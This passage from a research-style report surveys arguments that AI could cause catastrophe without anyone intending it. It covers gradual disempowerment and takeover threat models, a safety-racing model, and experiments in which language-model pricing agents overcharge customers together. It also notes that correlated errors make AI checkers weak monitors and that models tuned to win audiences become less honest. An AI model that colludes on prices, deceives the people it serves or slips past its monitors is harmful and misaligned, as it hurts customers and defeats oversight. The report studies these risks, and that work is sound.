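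| STAMP | A controller, human or machine, with a wrong picture of the process or no way to act on it | Missing, late or misleading feedback, often while every part works | More reliable parts, or a second approver with the same information | Most incidents come from a broken part, and replacing it is enough to stop them |
| The two-way split | A person who means harm, or an AI system that knowingly defies those responsible for it | Hostile attempts, or signs that a system is hiding what it does | Measures against carelessness that leave attackers and rogue systems free to act | Severe incidents often involve no intent to harm and no knowing defiance |

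## Arguments that catastrophe could come with no one intending it

Research on organisational accidents explains how one plant, ship or space agency comes to harm. Several writers have argued that something similar could happen to a whole society, and that many ordinary decisions to use AI could together cause people to permanently lose control over their future, or even die out. No such catastrophe has happened, so their arguments rest on premises, some much easier to believe than others.

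### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began *What failure looks like* (2019) by rejecting the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. He described two failures that he found more realistic, assuming that people do not learn how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. His argument for the slower one goes like this:

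1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It cannot use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.
2. Machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies.
3. Companies and governments will therefore point powerful systems at stand-ins for what people want, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer reported crimes in place of less crime.
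4. If a system pursues a stand-in hard enough, the stand-in and the real goal come apart. Complaints about the police might fall because the police suppress them.
5. People will notice and fix such problems for a while. Eventually the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will hand that job to machines too, and those machines will also pursue something easy to measure.

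Christiano concluded that people would gradually lose any real ability to influence society's direction. They might never all agree that this had happened, since for a while they really would be getting richer. He thought the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying today.

The first four premises describe exaggerated versions of familiar problems. The argument depends mainly on the fifth, which Carl Shulman questioned in the comments on Christiano's post. Shulman argued that if people had AI systems that did roughly what they wanted, they would use those systems to build better ones and to undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control. Either way, he did not expect the world to stay for long in the condition Christiano described.

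Christiano accepted that this stage might be short, but still thought it deserved attention because it would be people's last chance to act. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

This slow failure counts as unintended harm as long as the systems do not know that their owners would object. The second half of Christiano's post is outside this report's scope because it concerns systems that behave well to gain influence and stop behaving well once nobody can correct them.

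### Companies that trade beyond human direction

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. The main one concerns what he calls the production web:

1. Software that takes over management decisions lets a company work faster and negotiate better.
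2. Companies that keep people in charge of these decisions fall behind, so most companies automate.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade with one another until they can operate without supplies from anyone else.
4. Their goods are cheap and plentiful. Courts and regulators that look for harm to consumers find nothing to act on.
5. The companies' working objectives only roughly match what people want. By the time this is obvious, people depend on the companies too much to stop them.

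In the end, the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch infers that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might change little, and that it may be easier to reduce the pressure on all of them.

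Christiano was not persuaded. He asked in the comments why a company whose AI really served its shareholders would end up producing for the sake of producing. A loyal automated chief executive could tell the board where things were heading and ask for help in preventing it. It could also keep earning money and let the owners decide how to spend it. Christiano thought that preserving what people value would cost such a company very little, even over the very long run.

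Critch replied that by then the board would have told the automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company. The chief executive might warn the directors that it would serve them less well as a result, and they would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law might even forbid one. Critch accepted that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run, but he thought companies that ignored human values would gain a real advantage early on, when it mattered.

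This exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. Both men now describe a world where AI systems give honest warnings and people ignore them because they cannot agree to stop. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, suggested that people could ask their AI systems to design the agreement, since each system would have an incentive to cooperate if it thought the others might. Critch's story is a believable account of how boards lose oversight, but its ending is less convincing because the owners would have to keep failing to agree while they ran out of water.

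### Why careful teams might cut safety

Critch mentions an older example of such a process, in which AI companies lower their safety standards because any company that holds on to them falls behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had worked out a mathematical version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter. It has these variables:

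- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
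- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth about 0.8 to this team and losing is worth nothing, so the extra percentage point is worth about 0.008. The cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team does better by cutting safety.

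The other team makes the same calculation, so both keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. At that level, the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected value is 0.25, down from the 0.5 it would have had if both had kept to complete safety.

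The general rule comes from the same comparison. A small cut in safety brings a gain in proportion to *se*/μ and a cost in proportion to 1/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = μ / (*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, halving the enmity to 0.5 gives *s* = 1, so neither team cuts at all. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

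| | Two teams, no capabilities known | Five teams, no capabilities known | Two teams, each knows its own | Two teams, each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing how capable the teams are makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it takes risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the weaker team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Leading AI companies now publish their models' scores on shared tests, which probably moves them towards the right-hand column.

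Teams in the model cut safety because doing so gives them a real chance of finishing first, they care about finishing first, and they have no binding agreement. If they did not care who won, they would all choose complete safety. In the no-information case, they would also choose it if skill mattered enough (μ ≥ *en*).

Every team accepts the risk of disaster even though it knows exactly how likely disaster is and thinks no outcome is worse. The result therefore does not depend on malice or carelessness, though in legal terms the teams are reckless. It also does not require many competitors, although extra teams usually make things worse. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

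The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it allows only one prize and one kind of disaster. A real company might escape part of the harm it causes, which would give it more reason to cut safety than the teams in the model have. It might have less reason if a small accident would lose it customers long before it could cause a large one. Critch notes that some industries have seen races to the top. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industry, and that regulation has often ended them by making companies bear the cost. This is consistent with the model, since a penalty for poor precautions would change the payoffs. The model shows that good intentions are not enough to prevent a race, but it cannot show how strong the pressure on AI companies is.

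### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on people to function, and that AI could end that dependence. Competition between companies is another part of its argument.

1. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
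2. The need for people has kept the systems fairly responsive to what people want, though never perfectly so.
3. AI may become able to do most of this work, and firms, governments and individuals will all have reasons to let it.
4. Both kinds of influence will then weaken. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The three systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.

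Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive. Their argument does not assume that any AI system wants power.

The economic argument starts with wages. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and pay for work has been about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because they have earned money themselves. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

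Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would still replace human workers with AI. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that did not. A trained AI system can be copied, whereas a new expert needs years of education. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules about it, but few such rules apply to AI. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make those jobs harder to keep.

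The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or state benefits, while more and more of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most at this step. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend making institutions more resilient to many kinds of shock. Slow adoption would give people more time to protect their influence. But Kulveit and colleagues already assume that AI's abilities will improve gradually, so their argument still applies unless people use that time.

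One argument about culture relies on an analogy with evolution. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. Some harmful ones spread very well, but any that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create, choose and pass on culture by themselves. People might welcome the change at first, because an AI companion can be endlessly patient and an AI author can write a story for one reader.

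The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Sydney is also doubtful evidence of culture escaping its dependence on people, since people spread the story because they found it interesting. The argument about culture seems the weakest of the paper's three parts.

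The argument about the state is stronger. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration, and citizens can refuse to do any of these. On this account, states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring the public. If the police had no human officers, there would also be no officer who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while AI systems advised the politicians, drafted the laws and carried them out.

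Something like this has already happened without AI in "rentier states", the political science term for countries whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. Rentier states are probably the best evidence in the paper, but Norway suggests a limit. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while the state depended on its people can outlast some of that dependence.

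Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that each system would keep the others in check, as governments do when they regulate companies. First, influence between systems can work against people as well as for them. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Second, repairing one system can put more strain on another. If a government pays benefits to everyone who has lost a job to AI, this replaces their lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Third, the same incentives to replace people operate in every system at once, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others.

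Honest AI advisers would help less here than in Critch's story. A minister's adviser could point out that the new benefits made citizens dependent, but the minister might agree and still have no better way to feed people. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

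Still, people could lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent loss has to explain separately why each of these would fail. Kulveit and colleagues offer some reasons, for example that automated surveillance could make protest ineffective, but these describe only what might happen. They have much better evidence that people gain influence from being depended on than that losing this influence would be irreversible.

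### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a world that may keep working smoothly without human direction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead considers a slow process that ends in collapse. She contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with a "decisive" one, in which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

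In a decisive catastrophe, a single AI system causes harm that reaches nearly everything and keeps accelerating. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause local problems, which spread along particular connections, such as from trading programs to banks, and then reinforce one another.

She argues for taking the second kind seriously because AI causes many harms that interact, such as false information, insecure devices and lost jobs. None is existential on its own, but each can leave institutions less able to cope with the next. A sufficiently weakened society can collapse after a shock it would once have survived. If it cannot recover, the accumulated harms have led to an existential catastrophe. Her reasoning resembles Perrow's, applied to the economy, politics and the military instead of mechanical parts such as valves and pumps.

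Kasirzadeh illustrates this argument with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance has spread to democracies, and few people trust what they read. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, false stories hinder the response, failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

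This is an awkward example of harm that nobody intended. Attackers cause the blackout and criminals do much of the earlier damage, so it would count as misuse under the test in the first section. But the hypothesis does not depend on an attacker, because a solar storm could start the same sequence.

Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early warnings, but she leaves open where the critical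 thresholds lie. Until someone proposes a way to find them, it will be hard to tell a society that is close to collapse from one that has many problems.

### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change leads to more of the same. They leave out balancing feedback, which slows a process down, as when job losses lead to strikes and new laws. As a result, he writes, they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible because people react to what they think is happening to them. His example is a bank run, where a false belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. Similarly, people who expect to be replaced could start a political conflict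 long before any machine took over their work.

Jedlička overstates his case a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes partial recoveries along the way. Christiano expected populist movements for reform, and thought that some countries might slow down sharply but would then fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolutions at some length, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. They write that those who give in to the pressure to replace people will eventually displace those who resist it.

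He is right about the larger point, though, because none of these writers estimates how strong the resistance would be. Timing probably matters most. A strike works while the company still needs its workers, so Kulveit and colleagues' theory implies that people have the most leverage at the start, when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička's examples suggest that people might act early, but they don't show that acting early would turn out well. He expects that conflict over the approach of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

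### What surveys of experts found

Most surveys of AI experts have asked how likely a catastrophe is without asking how it would come about. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett took a different approach, which Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* compared with earlier polls. In August 2020, they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56 per cent. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

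- a single hostile AI system that quickly takes over the world
- many systems that seek influence and later fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's post
- systems that pursue easily measured goals, as in the first part of his post, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future
- a war between people that AI made possible or worse
- deliberate misuse

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70 per cent or more, while nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

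Only the scenario about easily measured goals clearly describes harm that nobody intended. The survey described war as having structural causes, but people would still have used the weapons deliberately. These experts therefore took unintended catastrophe seriously alongside takeover and misuse, but did not think it more likely. The survey covered a small group who had already chosen to work on AI risk, and it predates *Gradual Disempowerment* and most of today's AI systems.

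Later surveys are less informative about particular scenarios. AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, a response rate of 15 per cent according to its *FAQ*. The questionnaire combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it did not specify any mechanism. A poll before a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026 also combined the two outcomes. The 59 participants who agreed to publish their answers gave a median probability of 25 per cent that either would happen before 2100. They also chose which risks deserved more effort, from options that included takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by people using AI but had no separate entry for gradual loss of influence.

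Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described an AI takeover when asked how a disaster might happen. Some instead stressed structural dangers, including extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of human institutions.

Researchers outside AI safety seem to worry about different things. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about 4,250 AI researchers for their greatest worry, and only 3 per cent named an existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent) among the most common answers. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 per cent, so the people who answered may not be typical. Because respondents gave only their greatest worry, someone who chose jobs might still think gradual disempowerment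 quite likely.

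## Experiments on AI systems that interact or compete

The arguments about gradual loss of control concern whole economies, which are too large to reproduce in a laboratory. But researchers can let a few AI systems share a small market or a task and see whether the systems together cause harm that nobody asked for. They have done this most thoroughly with pricing.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

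Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost each shop 1 euro to supply. If each keeps setting its most profitable price given the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.47 euros. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash price and use it as the benchmark for competition. If one owner controlled both shops, the most profitable price would be about 1.92. Two separate owners would also earn more at 1.92 than at 1.47, but each could temporarily earn even more by charging slightly less and taking the other's customers. To keep prices high, they need some way to deter each other from undercutting, and an explicit agreement to keep prices high is generally illegal.

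Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning programs into a simulated market of this kind. Each program used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and stores what it has learned in a table:

1. The program looks up the prices that both firms charged in the last period. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 225 combinations.
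2. For every combination, the table has 15 estimates, one for each price the program could charge next. An estimate stands for the profit that a price will bring, both now and later.
3. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but less and less often as time goes on.
4. When the profit comes in, the program corrects the estimate it has just used:

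new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not send messages and started with no information about the market or about cooperating.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Average profits ended 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, they waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, in one example by about 13 per cent, from the shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Economists call this response punishment, and in more than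 95 per cent of cases it made the original cut unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues reduced δ, so that later punishment hardly counted, to test whether the programs had simply learned badly and missed a chance to earn more. At a δ of 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the gaps between the permitted prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also priced close to the competitive level. The high prices therefore depended on memory and on the value of future profit, as they should if punishment sustained them.

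Slow learning is a bigger problem for the result. At a middling setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if a period lasts five minutes, though prices began to rise much earlier. Most of what the programs learned also applied only to one opponent. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Adding competitors also weakened the effect, though the gain was still 56 per cent with four firms.

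Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set up almost the same market and had GPT-4 set the price for each of two firms over 300 periods. Each period, each agent received its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. The instructions gave long-run profit as the top priority and did not mention collusion, price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One version added a warning against anything that undermines profitability, and the other added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

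Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the warning about profitability, and combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. In February 2026 the researchers repeated this version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little over two-fifths of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The more capable model still overcharged, but it profited less from doing so than GPT-4 had.

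The agents' notes partly explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned a price war. The agents also reacted weakly to each other. When one changed its price by 10 cents, the other typically followed by about 1 cent in the next period, or by a fifth of a cent if its instructions included the reminder about sales. Calvano and colleagues hold that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment as well as high prices. By that standard, the evidence of collusion is weaker for language models than for Q-learning, although customers pay too much in both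 cases.

The high prices may also be less stable than they look. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions, the agent with the reminder about sales charged less and earned more than its rival. If the rival's owner noticed this, they would have a reason to change its instructions.

This counts as unintended harm under the test in the first section. Two shopkeepers could each ask a model to look after their profits, intending nothing worse, and end up overcharging their customers together, without the models defying anyone. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, so even a shopkeeper who checked first might have gone ahead. The case would be less clear if the agents could communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents used other ways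 of communicating to collude. An agent that arranges a price by message, after its owner has told it to obey the law, might well be acting knowingly.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market, among German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. No published list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers searched for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly in ways that suggested software had started setting their prices. Most of the changes fell around the time the software spread.

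A station might adopt the software because of something local, such as a new competitor, that also affects its profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. They found that margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when one station adopted and an increase of 28 per cent when both did. The margin is the part of the price above cost, so an increase of that size would raise a station's margin from 8 cents a litre to about 10.

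This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations forecast demand, because a lone station would have gained from that too. It fits Calvano's simulations much better. However, the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not observe how it set prices. A company that buys new software may also change other policies in the same year. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss another possibility, that the software's supplier acts as a hub through which its customers coordinate. If a supplier did this on purpose, the high margins would be the result of ordinary price-fixing by people.

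*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure in groups of AI systems. In collusion, systems cooperate when other people need them to compete. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals get in each other's way and leave everyone worse off. The four hospital ordering programs were in conflict, because each secured its own stock at the expense of the rest.

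### The same mistake in many places

AI systems can also cause harm together without any contact at all, if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers screen applicants by computer, and each program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the people who could do the job. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use one model and give it the same information, it rejects the same people everywhere, and the chance is one in ten. For 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five employers, the expected numbers are:

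| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with no wrongful rejection | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| People whom all five wrongly reject | 1 | 10,000 |

This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many systems fail on the same case because they share a model, data or design. An audit of any one employer would find the same 10 per cent error rate in both columns. More people avoid wrongful rejection altogether when employers share a model, but those who are wrongly rejected are rejected by every employer.

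*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in real hiring. The study used records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants through one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model then either recommended them for the job or did not. On average, the models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications. If ten decisions at that rate were independent, about one person in 6,000 would fail all ten. Among people who had applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent failed all ten. My rough one-in-6,000 figure would be higher if these people had chosen unusually selective jobs, but the researchers' own comparison also put the actual rate above chance.

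The decisions were linked for two reasons. Some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the other. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so even different models often scored the same data. In an older experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, rejections clustered only about as much as independent decisions would predict.

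The hiring records do not include whether each applicant could have done the job, so the number of mistaken rejections is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, and each applicant got at least one recommendation, which ruled out the explanation that some people suited no job at all. A person would have had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

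Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this would help, using several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but so were more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

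Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were surely a poor fit, and any competent recruiters would agree that they were.

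In another simulation, however, each firm had one place to fill and applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same favoured applicants received several offers. Firms did best when they all used the latest models, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them. Using a variety of models is therefore not always worthwhile if it means using a worse one.

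Later tests found the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

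Judging a large group of models by how often pairs of them fail together can also make the group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) describes a test in which 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions. That is 3.3 per cent, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairs. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company. Its exact size is uncertain because all the models failed together on so few questions.

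These results matter for safety because companies often use one AI system to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate for both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

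If two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time when ρ is 0 and 10 per cent of the time when ρ is 1. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 when they read each model's judgement from its internal activity. In the example, that would reduce shared errors only from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. In their data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when they read the models another way. A checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard unless it is also more accurate. Leveson and colleagues' objection to redundancy applies here, as it did to the shop's second approver.

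*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on what their agreement is compared with. Agreement can easily exceed the level expected from random guessing. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, people who have never met will also choose it, so some of the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured may come from the questions. This affects whether to blame the overlap on similarity between the models, but an applicant whom every employer rejects is harmed either way.

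### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly split a job among several AI agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. Since the agents share a goal, Hammond and colleagues would class most of their failures as miscoordination. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), read records of such teams at work in seven popular software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises an analysis of more than 200 runs, the failures fell into three groups:

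| Where the failure lay | Share |
|---|---|
| Specification, such as unclear instructions or roles | 41.8% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% |
| Checking of the result | 21.3% |

Coordination in the narrow sense therefore accounted for a little over a third of the failures. The rest were not all individual errors, which have no separate category. An agent working alone could repeat a step it has already finished, which counts under specification, or act against its own reasoning, which counts under coordination.

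The groups are also hard to separate. Suppose one agent stores dates with the day first, another reads them with the month first, and a third checks only that the program runs. A customer who booked for 3 April gets a room on 4 March. One could blame the instructions for not specifying a date format, the first two agents for not asking each other which format to use, or the third for checking too little. The percentages partly reflect how the people who sorted the runs made such choices.

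Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them as saying that even organisations of "sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. This resembles Perrow's and Leveson's views on accidents in systems such as power plants. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to solve the problem with redundancy and consensus among agents, which will work only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

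Separating the effects of coordination from individual ability requires giving the same job to a team and to a single agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites such a comparison by Xu and colleagues (2026), in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat the teams at much lower cost. This suggests that coordinating can use up whatever a team gains by dividing the job. The comparison does not show what percentage of team failures coordination causes, because a team and a single agent may fail on the same task for the same reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also cites research on agents that debate an answer, where pressure to agree could silence a minority that was right.

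*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines more closely how this happens over several rounds of discussion. The researchers allowed each failure to have more than one label because several causes often interacted, as Perrow's theory would predict. However, they studied only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so the same misunderstandings may also be common in discussions that end in a correct one.

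### Models tuned to win

In the experiments so far, harm came from systems that worked together too well, failed in the same way or got their work mixed up. Competition can also change a system before it ever meets a rival, if developers train it on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by tuning language models to succeed with simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful and less honest:

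| Setting | Gain | Harm |
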